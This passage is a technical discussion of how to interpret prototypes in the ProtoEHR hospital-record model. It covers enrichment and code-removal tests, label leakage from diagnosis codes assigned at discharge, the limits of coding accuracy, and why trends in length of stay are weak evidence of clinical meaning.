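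In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for a model trained on the diagnoses of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal numbers into features that are each active for only some inputs. As with prototypes, someone has to work out what each feature means clinically. One feature responded to reflux disease. Patients who also had gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach or upper intestine) accounted for 99.6% of its total activation, whereas Antal and colleagues expected 31.2% based on the diagnoses that activated it. Gastritis or duodenitis therefore affected the feature beyond the usual link with reflux.

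They also found features that reflected how people enter data. One responded mainly to self-reported diagnoses dated 1 July, the date the database fills in when the real one is missing. ProtoEHR has no dates in its input, but a prototype could still reflect a habit of the hospital's coding staff.

### Changing a record and rerunning the model

Enrichment shows which codes accompany a high weight. To find out which codes cause the model to assign that weight, one has to change a patient's record and run the model again. This tests only the model's calculation and does not show why patients stay in hospital.

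Antal and colleagues did this with the reflux feature. When they added an earlier gastritis code to 128 records, the feature became active in 98.4% of them. They then took 128 records in which the feature was active and removed any earlier gastritis codes. The feature stayed active in 68.0% of these records, mostly because 86 of them had no earlier code to remove. It must have switched off in 41 of the 42 records that they edited.

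For prototype 0, the test could work as follows:

1. Select patients who had a bypass and give the prototype a high weight.
2. Delete the bypass code, or swap it for an unrelated code.
3. Rerun the whole model with the same parameters and the same other patients in the batch.
4. Record the change in the importance weight and in the match score before the softmax.
5. Repeat the test with other codes from the same visit for comparison.
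6. Add the bypass code to the records of patients who give the prototype a low weight.

Swapping a code has an advantage over deleting it because ProtoEHR averages the codes of a visit. If a visit has 22 codes, deleting one raises the share of each remaining code from 4.5% to 4.8%, so the weight could change for reasons unrelated to bypass surgery. A swap leaves the shares unchanged. The match score matters because prototype 0 can also lose weight if the edited record matches another prototype better.

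Testing one code at a time can miss important codes that carry overlapping information. Suppose a patient's weight is 0.62 and falls to 0.58 without the bypass code, to 0.57 without extracorporeal circulation and to 0.21 without both. These numbers are invented too, but the pattern is plausible. Each code seems unimportant when removed alone because the other still indicates the operation. ProtoEHR's knowledge graph may strengthen this effect, since each code's embedding partly reflects the codes linked to it. Researchers should therefore also remove related codes as a group.

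Edited records can be unrealistic. A record with a heart-lung machine but no heart operation is probably unlike any in the training data, and the odd combination itself may affect the model's output. Replacing the bypass and its related codes with those of another major operation would give a more realistic record.

A deletion score calculated from stored results, without rerunning the model, can fail to show which evidence the model uses. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) tested such scores on a model that detects conditions such as a fast heartbeat, comparing the trained model with a version whose output head was randomised. The rank-based scores were nearly the same for both, so they couldn't distinguish the two versions. For a fast heartbeat in electrocardiograms, one score was 0.253 for the trained version and 0.248 for the randomised one.

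### Reading the closest patients' records

Another option is to read the records of the patients who best match a prototype. Unlike a table of counts, a full record shows which codes occurred together and in which visits.

However, a model may give high similarity scores to things that don't look similar to a person. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models for images, describes a bird classifier that gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that can look quite different to people. A model that predicts more accurately doesn't necessarily have prototypes that make more sense to people. In the electrocardiogram study in *ProtoSSL*, a rival model predicted more accurately, but the medical students were less consistent in judging its prototypes to be good examples of the diagnosis.

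A single patient's record includes conditions unrelated to the prototype. If the closest match for prototype 0 has gout, a reader can't tell from that record alone whether gout is related to the prototype. Reading ten or more matching records, together with their match scores, makes the reader less likely to mistake an unrelated condition for a related one.

| Method | What speaks for it | How it can mislead |
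|---|---|---|
| Frequency | It is simple and shows what the patients usually have | Common codes appear in every list |
| Enrichment | It shows what sets the group apart | Rare codes give unstable ratios, and a code may only accompany another one |
| Closest real patients | They show a whole course of care | Some of their conditions are incidental, and the model's idea of similarity may differ from a doctor's |
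| Code removal | It tests what changes the weight | Codes can stand in for each other, and edited records can be unrealistic |

A sensible order is to use enrichment to find candidate codes, read some records to form a hypothesis, and then test it by changing codes. Cai and colleagues looked only at code frequency, so "heart surgery" and "severe illness" are both still hypotheses.

### Random directions and repeated training

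Enriched codes don't prove that training gave a prototype its meaning. Antal and colleagues found that random directions in their model's internal space also showed broad enrichment, and on some measures were more enriched than the features of the sparse autoencoder. This is unsurprising because similar patients have similar embeddings, so the patients at the far end of almost any direction will share some codes. A useful control for ProtoEHR would be to rank patients by their match with random vectors and measure how enriched the codes of the top 300 are.

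A prototype may also fail to reappear when developers retrain the model. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, found features with convincing labels in a model of hospital records. One responded to sedatives, opioids and propofol, a combination typical of patients on a ventilator. But only 21% of the features recurred across three random seeds (different random starting points), and Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations. In the UK Biobank model, 53% of the sufficiently active features recurred in at least two of three runs.

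Both studies retrained only the sparse autoencoder, not the underlying model, so these figures don't apply directly to ProtoEHR. But ProtoEHR's prototypes also start as random vectors, and the error margins that Cai and colleagues report come from resampling, not retraining. If a heart surgery prototype appeared in most of ten training runs, the label would be much more convincing.

### Whether the weights form groups

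Cai and colleagues also ran a numerical check on the prototypes. For each test patient, they took the importance weights at each level as a vector. They then used K-means, a standard method that divides data into a chosen number of clusters, and calculated silhouette scores. A patient's silhouette score compares a, the average distance to the other patients in the same cluster, with b, the average distance to those in the nearest other cluster:

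silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Scores near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 mean that the clusters overlap. The results were:

| Level | Mortality | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Visit | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Patient | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Cai and colleagues concluded that the prototypes capture similarities between patients and form a clinical pattern that helps prediction. They also took the scores to mean that the patient level is important for predicting mortality and that all three levels contribute equally to predicting length of stay.

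The scores show that patients' weights fall into groups, most clearly at the patient level for mortality. But the calculation uses neither codes nor outcomes, so the scores could be just as high if the weights separated patients by record length. The scores measure how well the groups separate, not how much a level contributes to the prediction.

The levels are also hard to compare. Cai and colleagues don't report the number of clusters, which affects the score, and the vectors differ in length, with 32 or 64 weights at the code level and at most 16 at the patient level.

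A high score can even be a sign of a problem. In *Self-Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks for Diagnosis Prediction*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2025) built a model called SHy that sorts a patient's diagnoses into five weighted groups. When they removed the part of the training that prevents extreme weights, most patients had weights of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and only one group contained any diagnoses. This version still beat the full model on all three measures of explanation quality. Similarly, if ProtoEHR put nearly all the weight on the same prototype for most patients, their vectors would be almost identical and form a very tight cluster. A plot of the weights would show whether this explains the score of 0.81.

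Violán and colleagues checked their groups more thoroughly. They chose the number of clusters with a published index, repeated the clustering on 100 resampled datasets, and calculated the enrichment of each disease. The clusters were very stable, with average scores of 0.98 for women and 0.90 for men on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. But no disease reached an enrichment of 2 in the largest cluster, which contained about 40% of the patients of each sex.

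## Checking when the codes were recorded

Even if prototype 0 does represent heart surgery, doctors can use that explanation only if a record of the surgery would have been available to the model when they needed the forecast. Label leakage is the use of inputs that give away the outcome but would not yet exist when the forecast is needed. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, warn that any information from after the intended moment of use can cause this.

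Ramadan, Liu and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025). Doctors diagnose appendicitis, and the patient goes into septic shock, has a cardiac arrest several days later and dies. Early in the stay, only the abdominal pain would be in the record. A model that receives every code from the finished stay also receives the cardiac arrest code, so it can easily "predict" the death.

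### What each ProtoEHR task uses

Cai and colleagues define a different input for each task, and the definitions show when the input would be complete:

| Task | Codes from the last visit in the input | When the input is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | None | After discharge from the visit before |
| Readmission | None | After discharge from the visit before |
| Length of stay | Diagnoses, procedures and drugs | After discharge from the last visit |
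| Drug recommendation | Diagnoses and procedures | After discharge from the last visit |
| Diagnosis groups | Procedures and drugs | At the end of the last visit or later |

For length of stay, Cai and colleagues want to predict the length of the last visit. By the time that visit's diagnosis codes are final, the patient has gone home and the hospital knows how long the stay was.

The mortality and readmission tasks avoid this problem but have a smaller one. By definition, they include only patients who have a later visit, which nobody could know at discharge. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) advise against selecting patients by anything that happens after the moment of prediction. The two tasks therefore don't show how well ProtoEHR would work for everyone who leaves hospital.

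### The same task in PyHealth

ProtoEHR's length-of-stay task follows a convention also found in PyHealth, a widely used toolkit for building health record models. PyHealth's task is to predict the length of the "current hospital visit" from that visit's own diagnoses, procedures and drugs. The toolkit offers it for MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, the intensive care database eICU and databases in the common OMOP format.

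PyHealth's standard task for predicting length of stay uses information from the whole stay by default, as its source code shows. For each visit, the program collects all the codes, subtracts the admission time from the discharge time and sorts the result into the same ten classes that ProtoEHR uses. It skips visits that lack a diagnosis, a procedure or a drug, so the choice of visits also depends on what happened by the end of the stay.

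The convention does not make comparisons between models unfair. Cai and colleagues tested ProtoEHR and its six competitors on the same task, so ProtoEHR's lead in accuracy may be real. But its F1 score measures how well it estimates the length of a stay that has already ended. A forecast at admission would have less information and would probably be less accurate.

### When hospital staff assign the codes

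In MIMIC-IV, the hospital bills for diagnoses at discharge, after trained staff have read the signed clinical notes. The documentation of its *diagnoses_icd* table lists columns for the patient, hospital stay, code, code version and priority, but none for a date. In MIMIC-III, the hospital also generates the codes for billing at the end of the stay, according to the documentation of its *diagnoses_icd* table.

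Procedures are slightly easier to place in time, because MIMIC's *procedures_icd* table gives the day of each one, though not the hour. However, staff assign the codes at the end of the stay, according to MIMIC's page *The d_icd_procedures table*, so the date shows when a procedure took place, not when its code entered the system. Albu and colleagues describe the same difficulty with another set of procedure codes, which staff sometimes enter at the time of the procedure and sometimes after discharge.

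Emergency department diagnoses also come too late for a prediction on arrival. Staff determine them after the patient has left the department, according to MIMIC's *The diagnosis table*.

### Predicting death from codes assigned after death

Ramadan and colleagues tested how well diagnosis codes alone could predict death during the same admission. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three standard models on the codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs, and tested them on patients who were not in the training data.

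They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression reached 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. These scores were higher than those of published models that used the same data and many more kinds of information.

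The most important codes in the logistic regression were cardiac arrest, which multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death (113) and palliative care (98). The random forest relied most on palliative care, and XGBoost relied most on an order not to resuscitate the patient. Such codes often describe the end of a fatal stay, so they come too late to warn a doctor.

The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input for XGBoost. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death. A model may therefore use a code for reasons that have little to do with its clinical meaning, which is also a reason for caution when interpreting prototypes by their codes.

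Ramadan and colleagues did not train a comparison model on only the information available at admission, so they did not measure how much of the 0.976 came from information recorded later. ProtoEHR, which uses only earlier visits to predict death, has an AUROC of 0.892 on MIMIC-IV. The gap between the two scores can't be used to estimate the effect of the later information, because the patients and the time window also differ.

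Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, taking those with the most citations per year first. Ninety-two predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as inputs. Both databases carry explicit warnings against this. The researchers suspect the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, but have no evidence for that.

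### Why present-on-admission flags are not enough

US hospitals add a present-on-admission flag to most of the diagnoses they bill. The main values are Y for yes, N for no, U for insufficient documentation and W if the doctor cannot determine the answer. The diagnosis table in MIMIC-IV has no such flag, so keeping only the diagnoses marked Y is not possible for ProtoEHR. Elsewhere, this filter would remove only some of the hindsight.

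The flag shows whether the patient had the condition on admission, but not whether anyone knew about it at the time. Hospitals add the flags after assigning the final set of codes, according to *Coding*, a guidance page from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* for fiscal year 2027, doctors have no deadline for documenting that a condition was present, and a definite diagnosis may take several days.

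For example, a patient may arrive with pneumonia, and a doctor may identify the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as the cause a few days later. The code that names the bacterium still gets a Y, because the infection was present on admission. A model that received this code on the first day would be using the result of a test that the laboratory had not finished.

The flag's cutoff can also differ from the time of prediction. Under the CDC guidelines, a condition counts as present on admission if it develops before the order for inpatient admission, including in the emergency department or during outpatient surgery. If the prediction is made when the patient arrives in the emergency department, some conditions flagged Y would not yet have developed.

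Present-on-admission flags can also be wrong or missing. *Accuracy assessment of patient safety incident (PSI) codes and present-on-admission (POA) indicators* (2024) covers 1,032 confirmed adverse events in Korean hospitals. Only 90 (8.7%) had a matching code flagged N (not present on admission). For the rest, the code was missing or was not flagged N. A complication wrongly flagged Y would pass the filter, though a missing code leaks no information.

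### Which prototype codes doctors could know at admission

The codes that Cai and colleagues list for prototypes 0 and 13 have no dates, so they can only be sorted by when doctors usually learn of such conditions and procedures:

| When doctors usually know | Prototype 0 (long stays) | Prototype 13 (short stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Before or at admission | Hypertension; lipid disorders | Hypertension; alcohol-related disorders |
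| At admission if planned, otherwise during the stay | Coronary bypass; heart-lung machine; other operations on vessels | None |
| Often within the first hours | None | Chest X-ray; electrocardiogram; CT scan |
| During the stay | Surgical or medical complications; vascular catheterization; tube or vein feeding | Nonspecific chest pain as the final diagnosis |
| Unclear from the category | Residual codes; other aftercare | Residual codes; cardiac dysrhythmias; other diagnostic procedures; other therapeutic procedures |

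Individual patients can differ. A complication of an earlier operation may be the reason for the admission, and some patients already receive tube feeding at home.

Chest pain does not clearly belong in the first row. Patients usually report it on arrival, but the code comes from the final record. If doctors had found a heart attack, they would probably have recorded that instead. A code for nonspecific chest pain therefore suggests that they found no more specific cause, which they could not have known at the start. The short-stay prototype may also depend on information that was unavailable then.

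Cai and colleagues based their interpretation of prototype 0 on complications, vascular catheterization and use of the heart-lung machine. All three usually occur during the stay, although a surgeon may know in advance that a patient will need the machine.

### A sensible explanation that comes too late

Take an invented patient who enters hospital for a planned bypass and goes home on day 17:

| Day | New information | Length-of-stay classes still possible |
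|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hypertension, lipid disorder, planned bypass | 10 |
| 1 | Bypass with a heart-lung machine | 9 |
| 6 | Wound infection | 4 |
| 9 | Tube feeding | 2 |
| 17 | Discharge, followed by the final diagnosis codes | 1 |

When tube feeding starts on day 9, the patient has already stayed too long for eight of the ten classes. The feeding may still help predict whether the stay will go beyond day 14, but it can't be used on day 0 to predict that the stay will exceed a week. ProtoEHR receives the infection and the feeding together with the planned operation, and its explanation doesn't separate them by when they were recorded.

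Codes for infection and tube feeding may partly be a result of a long stay as well as a cause, because patients who stay longer have more time to develop these problems. A prototype built from such codes makes medical sense and can help a model recognise long stays, but it cannot explain a prediction made at admission.

### When hindsight is harmless

Many codes describe conditions that doctors knew about from the start. Ramadan and colleagues accept that it is safe to assume this of chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension, because staff often carry these codes over from earlier visits. They also mention broken limbs and burns, which doctors recognise soon after admission. A prototype that depended mainly on such conditions could support an early forecast, provided the model took them from a source available when the forecast was made.

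A planned operation is also known in advance. If prototype 0 responds mainly to planned bypass surgery, a version that uses data from the operating schedule might work on the first day. The published lists don't show how many of the operations were planned.

Using codes recorded after the fact is also harmless when a hospital reviews stays that have already ended, which is one of the uses Cai and colleagues propose. The timing matters if clinicians want to explain a patient's deterioration while the patient is still in hospital.

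Prototypes from the mortality and readmission tasks would be better candidates for early explanations, but Cai and colleagues published code lists only for length of stay.

### What a code says about the patient

Even a code with a reliable date is an imperfect record of a patient's condition. Lasko and colleagues point out that the data in a health record depend on local practice and financial incentives as well as on disease. In MIMIC-III, for example, the order of the diagnoses affects how much the hospital is paid. ProtoEHR ignores the order, but it still depends on which codes the staff chose to enter.

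*Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared diagnosis codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including anaemia, acute kidney injury and high potassium. The comparison covered 59,298 admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto, and 24,639 admissions of children and 159,985 of adults at Stanford.

The average sensitivity was 0.203, so only about one in five admissions with an abnormal result had the matching code. The average specificity was 0.984, so the code was rare when the result was normal. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 admissions had a condition, about 20 of those 100 would have the code, as would about 14 of the other 900. We could infer little about a patient from a missing code, and only about 60% of the admissions with the code would have the condition.

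The two groups of children also received codes at very different rates. By the same threshold, platelet counts were low in 11.9% of the Toronto admissions and 15.6% of the Stanford admissions, but only 0.3% and 8.7% had a code for it. Across the seven conditions, the odds of a code were 2.2 to 18.4 times higher at Stanford. Guo and colleagues found that differences in test results did not explain this gap.

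Codes may be less complete for conditions defined by laboratory results than for others, because doctors often see no need to record a mild abnormality as a diagnosis. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (2026), a review of 280 studies, covers a wider range of conditions. The middle half of its estimates of sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition who were coded as having it, lay between 44.0% and 91.4%. For the share of coded patients who had the condition, the middle half lay between 59.4% and 91.1%.

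Procedure codes can be incomplete too. The MIMIC-IV table includes only procedures the hospital billed for and leaves out those that doctors or other providers billed for separately.

In a prototype model, two patients with the same illness can receive different importance weights because their hospitals code differently. Enrichment has the same limitation, since it compares how often staff recorded a condition, not how often patients had it. A prototype that seems to represent complications could partly represent thorough documentation. Testing the model at a second hospital, or comparing the codes with laboratory results where possible, would help distinguish complications from thorough documentation.

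### Repeating the analysis without hindsight

Cai and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could compare three versions of the length-of-stay task:

| Version | Input | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All codes, including those from the current visit | Review of a finished stay |
| Earlier visits | Codes from previous visits only | Forecast at admission |
| Time-stamped | Earlier codes plus data stored during the first 24 hours | Forecast after one day |

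The second version needs little new work, because ProtoEHR already uses this input for readmission. Patients on their first visit would have no codes, so the researchers should report how many they left out. Ramadan and colleagues add that even codes from earlier visits can change during disputes with insurers, so developers should check that they use the codes recorded at the time of prediction.

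The comparison could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the moment of prediction first.** For a forecast after 24 hours, leave out patients who have already gone home and predict how much longer the others will stay.
2. **Find out when each input entered the hospital's system.** Ramadan and colleagues recommend using this storage time. As Albu and colleagues explain, the result of a blood culture can arrive more than a day after a nurse takes the sample, so using the time of the sample would leak the result.
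3. **Treat inputs without an exact time as late.** Albu and colleagues suggest placing diagnosis codes at the end of the admission, and drug orders that have only a date at the end of that day. The same rule can apply to procedures in MIMIC-IV. Since their codes come later still, a hospital that uses the model would need another source, such as its operating records.
4. **Retrain the model for each version.** Deleting codes from the input of the original model is not enough, because its prototypes come from complete stays. All versions should use the same patients and the same division into training and test data.
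5. **Replay some records.** Cut each record off at the moment of prediction, prepare the input again and compare it with the input prepared from the full record. If they differ, later information has leaked in.
6. **Compare the scores and interpret the prototypes again.** This means recalculating the importance weights, the enriched codes and the trend with length of stay for each version.

If accuracy falls sharply without the codes from the current visit, the original model depended heavily on information recorded after the fact. If a prototype for planned heart surgery appears again in the time-stamped version, doctors could see that explanation on the second day of a stay. If the codes for complications and tube feeding are no longer enriched, the original interpretation applies only to finished stays.

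## Reading how a prototype's weight changes with length of stay

The main evidence that Cai and colleagues offer for the meaning of their prototypes is a trend. They averaged the importance weights of the patients in each of the ten length-of-stay classes. At all three levels, some prototypes gain weight steadily from the shortest stays to the longest, and others lose it. They give figures for two patient-level prototypes:

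| Prototype | Average weight, shortest stays | Average weight, longest stays | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0034 | 0.62 | About 180 times higher |
| 13 | 0.18 | 0.0097 | About 19 times lower |

If the 16 prototypes shared the weight evenly, each would have 0.0625. Prototype 0 starts at about a twentieth of that, and prototype 13 ends at about a sixth of it. In the shortest stays, the two together account for only 18% of the patient-level weight. The rest goes to prototypes whose codes Cai and colleagues did not publish.

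With an average weight of 0.62, every patient in the longest-stay class might have a weight near 0.62, or 62% of them might have a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. The heat map would look the same in both cases, but in the second, prototype 0 would be irrelevant to more than a third of these patients.

The heat maps also show only the five most important prototypes at each level. At the patient level, these are numbers 0, 12, 13, 14 and 15, which are consecutive if 0 follows 15. Five prototypes picked at random from 16 would be consecutive in this way only 0.4% of the time. This may be a coincidence, or the developers may have sorted the prototypes before numbering them. If they sorted them by trend, the other 11 may have much weaker trends than the five in the plot.

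### Why an accurate model produces such trends

A steady rise across ten classes is very unlikely to be due to chance, because ten averages in random order would be in ascending order only once in 3,628,800 cases. But we may still learn little about medicine from the trend, since an accurate model would probably produce one anyway.

In ProtoEHR's final calculation, only the weights differ between patients. If the predictions for long and short stays differ, the weights have to differ too. Take an invented model with two prototypes, A and B, whose weights add up to 1. Its last step is:

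predicted days = 2 + 10 × weight of A

For its predictions to be right, the weights must be as follows:

| Actual stay in days | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A's weight would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 whether A represented heart surgery, transfers from other hospitals or a habit of the coding staff. A less accurate model would have a flatter trend. If it predicted an average of 5 days for patients who stayed 3 and 9 days for patients who stayed 11, A's average weight would rise only from 0.3 to 0.7.

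ProtoEHR has more freedom than this, because it has more prototypes and calculates a score for each class instead of a number of days. One of its prototypes could peak at five days without making the model less accurate. However, the softmax function favours steady trends. Suppose that patients' vectors move in one direction as stays get longer, and that s measures how far they have moved. The match score of prototype j is then s × k_j, where k_j is a fixed number. For three prototypes with k values of −1, 0 and 1, the weights are:

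| s | P (k = −1) | Q (k = 0) | R (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (short stays) | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 (long stays) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

R's weight rises throughout, P's falls throughout, and Q's peaks in the middle. The same pattern holds for any number of prototypes because, as s increases, the relative rate of change of a weight is k_j minus the weighted average of all the k values. So the weight of the prototype with the highest k always rises and that of the prototype with the lowest k always falls, even if both prototypes are random vectors. Real patients don't line up this neatly, but the better a model arranges them by length of stay, the more closely its weights will follow this pattern.

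The plot is still worth making, because a missing trend would be a sign of a problem with the weights or the model. When there is a trend, it shows which prototypes deserve a closer look. Le and colleagues use the term "implicit" for prototypes that contribute to a prediction but have no link to anything a person can interpret. The arithmetic above also applies to implicit prototypes.

### Controls for the trend

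Cai and colleagues report no controls for the trend. The three below are proposals.

The first is to freeze the stored prototypes at their random starting values and train the rest of the model as usual. If the frozen prototypes show equally steady trends, the trends are not evidence that training gave the prototypes clinical meaning. The model would still learn how to match patients to the frozen prototypes, so its accuracy might hardly change. Researchers should therefore report the accuracy of both versions and repeat the test with several sets of random values.

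The second check is to compare patients who have the same diagnosis, operation or level of severity. If prototype 0 marks only heart surgery, its weight should be similar for bypass patients who leave after six days and those who leave after 16. If its weight rises steeply with length of stay among bypass patients, it must reflect something else in their records, perhaps complications. The trend has to be in prototype 0 itself, because the model must tell these patients apart somehow and some prototype will probably show a trend within the group.

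The third is to show the spread of the weights as well as the averages. For each class, a plot could show the median weight and the range that covers the middle half of patients. If these ranges overlap heavily between neighbouring classes, a doctor can't infer much from one patient's weight.

### How closely length of stay follows severity

Cai and colleagues infer severe conditions with gradual recovery from long stays, and milder conditions from short ones. This inference has some support. In *Hospital length of stay prediction tools for all hospital admissions*, a review of 39 studies, Gokhale, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found that severity scores and other illnesses were among the important predictors of a long stay.

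Lee and Park (2025), in *Relationships Among Comorbidities, Disease Severity, and Hospitalization Duration in the United States*, give figures for 748,572 hospital patients. They used a severity scale that runs from minor to extreme loss of function. The percentages below follow from their counts:

| Severity | Patients | Stayed more than a week | Share of all stays over a week |
|---|---|---|---|
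| Minor | 207,703 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Moderate | 304,162 | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Major | 187,303 | 23.9% | 39.8% |
| Extreme | 49,209 | 54.3% | 23.7% |

The most severely ill patients were about 12 times as likely as the least ill to stay more than a week. But 46% of the most severely ill stayed a week or less, and patients with minor or moderate severity accounted for more than a third of the longer stays. A prototype whose weight increases with length of stay may well track severity, but the trend alone is weak evidence that it does.

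#### Deaths that end a stay early

Some very ill patients have short stays because they die. *Use of oXiris® hemoadsorption in sepsis and acute kidney injury* describes a small Colombian intensive care cohort in which survivors stayed a median of 21 days and patients who died stayed 8. Those who died were more severely ill at the start, and the severity score did not correlate with length of stay.

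Death can also follow a long stay. Sîrbu, Pîslaru and colleagues (2026), in *Comorbidity Count Versus the Charlson Comorbidity Index in Predicting Hospital Stay*, studied 624 patients aged 65 or over with a hip fracture. The median stay was 10 days. The 11 patients who died without an operation stayed a median of 6 days, while the 22 who died after one stayed a median of 17.5 days. These groups are small, but they show that patients can die after either a short or a long stay.

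A treatment that saves lives may lengthen the average stay. *Adjunctive mild controlled hypothermia for moderate necrotizing enterocolitis* compares very small newborns who were cooled to treat a serious bowel disease with others who were not. Fewer of the cooled infants died, and their average stay was 82 days instead of 60. The paper attributes the longer stays to better survival, but that can't be the whole reason, because the cooled infants also stayed longer among survivors alone (96 days against 76).

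In other settings, long stays do indicate severe illness. *ICU Length of Stay Patterns and In-Hospital Mortality* (Pantis, Popoviciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 1,332 intensive care patients in Romania, 61.0% of those who stayed more than five days died, compared with 43.5% of the rest. Adjusting for age, diabetes and organ support such as mechanical ventilation removed the difference (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.69 to 1.25).

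Early deaths probably have little effect on ProtoEHR's overall averages, since only about 2% of MIMIC-IV admissions end in death, but they could matter much more among the sickest patients. *Does Source of Admission Matter?*, which compares older patients admitted from nursing homes with those admitted from their own homes, recommends treating death as a competing event when analysing the time until patients leave hospital alive. A simple first step would be to replot ProtoEHR's trends for patients who left hospital alive.

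#### Operations with a usual recovery time

A patient can also spend a week or more in hospital because an operation normally requires it. Sîrbu and colleagues found that half of the patients who had surgery for a hip fracture stayed between five and seven days afterwards. Hip fractures are emergencies, but this narrow range shows how strongly an operation can determine the length of recovery.

The length of stay in that hospital depended mostly on the wait for the operation, with a correlation of 0.67. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the stay includes the wait. The Charlson index, a standard score for serious chronic illness, had a correlation of −0.03 with length of stay. A simple count of patients' other conditions correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.12.

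If prototype 0 mainly represents planned heart surgery, its patients need not be severely ill. Patients admitted on the day of their surgery often have a fairly low risk of death. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* reports death rates for intensive care patients in the MIMIC databases who had atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Of the 2,035 admitted on the day of surgery, 28 (1.4%) died, compared with 1,029 of the 9,814 emergency patients (10.5%).

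#### Patients who are well enough to leave

Many patients stay in hospital after their treatment has ended. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 14.2% of hospital stays in England in 2025–26 involved a delayed discharge, and 3.7% involved a delay of seven days or more. In April 2026, patients who no longer needed hospital care accounted for 14.7% of all bed days. Some were waiting for prescriptions or transport, and others for social care or suitable housing.

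The King's Fund's *Waiting to get in, waiting to get out* reports an average of nearly 13,000 such patients a day over the last four years, so the problem extends beyond one bad month.

Insurance is another cause of delayed discharge in the US. The Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association counted 2,103 patients awaiting transfer in 48 hospitals in one April, and hospital case managers named private insurers' administrative barriers among the top reasons. The MIMIC hospital is also in Massachusetts, but the count may not represent the years in the database.

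Among patients who went on to a post-acute care facility in 2024, those with Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, had stayed in hospital 12.6% longer than those with traditional Medicare (Becker's Hospital Review, *Rising post-acute discharge delays among hospitals' top challenges*). The two groups may differ in health, so insurance rules may not explain the whole gap.

Even an average delay in discharge can change a patient's class in ProtoEHR's length-of-stay task. The Capitolist's *243,000 Florida Patients Faced Delays Leaving Hospitals* (2026) reports a Florida Hospital Association survey that estimated 781,000 extra days for 243,000 patients in one year, an average of 3.2 days each. The association has an interest in drawing attention to the problem. With that delay, a patient ready to leave after five days would leave after about eight and move from a one-day class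 to the class for the second week.

ProtoEHR receives no information about care home places or insurers' approvals, but it does receive diagnoses that make waiting for them more likely, such as those of frail patients who can't return home alone. A prototype's weight could therefore rise with length of stay because its patients are hard to discharge. If a hospital records the day each patient was well enough to leave, researchers could split the stay at that point. The weight of a prototype for severe illness should track the time before that day more closely than the time after it.

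Length of stay also depends on local organisation. Gokhale and colleagues cite average stays that differ up to three- to fourfold between Australian hospitals, partly for reasons unrelated to patients' conditions. The same prototype could therefore show a different trend in another hospital even if the patients there were equally ill.

### Level weights by task

Cai and colleagues also compared the level weights across ProtoEHR's five tasks. Patient-level prototypes had the most weight for mortality, which they consider intuitive because that task concerns the patient's overall health. They describe recommending drugs and recognizing phenotypes (groups of diagnoses) as code-level tasks, but visit-level prototypes contributed more to phenotype recognition than to drug recommendation.

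They attributed this to patients' diagnoses carrying over between visits more than their drugs do. To check, they compared the codes from patients' visits with the codes the model had to predict. They used the Jaccard score, which is the number of codes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a patient received drugs A, B, C and D at one visit and C, D and E at the next, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. The average score was higher for phenotypes (0.439) than for drugs (0.287), as they had expected.

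The Jaccard scores are better evidence than Cai and colleagues' interpretation of the codes, which they made after seeing the trend. The idea about diagnoses and drugs implied a result that was not already in the level weights, and the Jaccard scores could have contradicted it. But Cai and colleagues calculated the weights and the scores from the same test patients, so they tested the idea on a separate measurement but not on new patients. With only two tasks to compare, a guess would also have had an even chance of being right.

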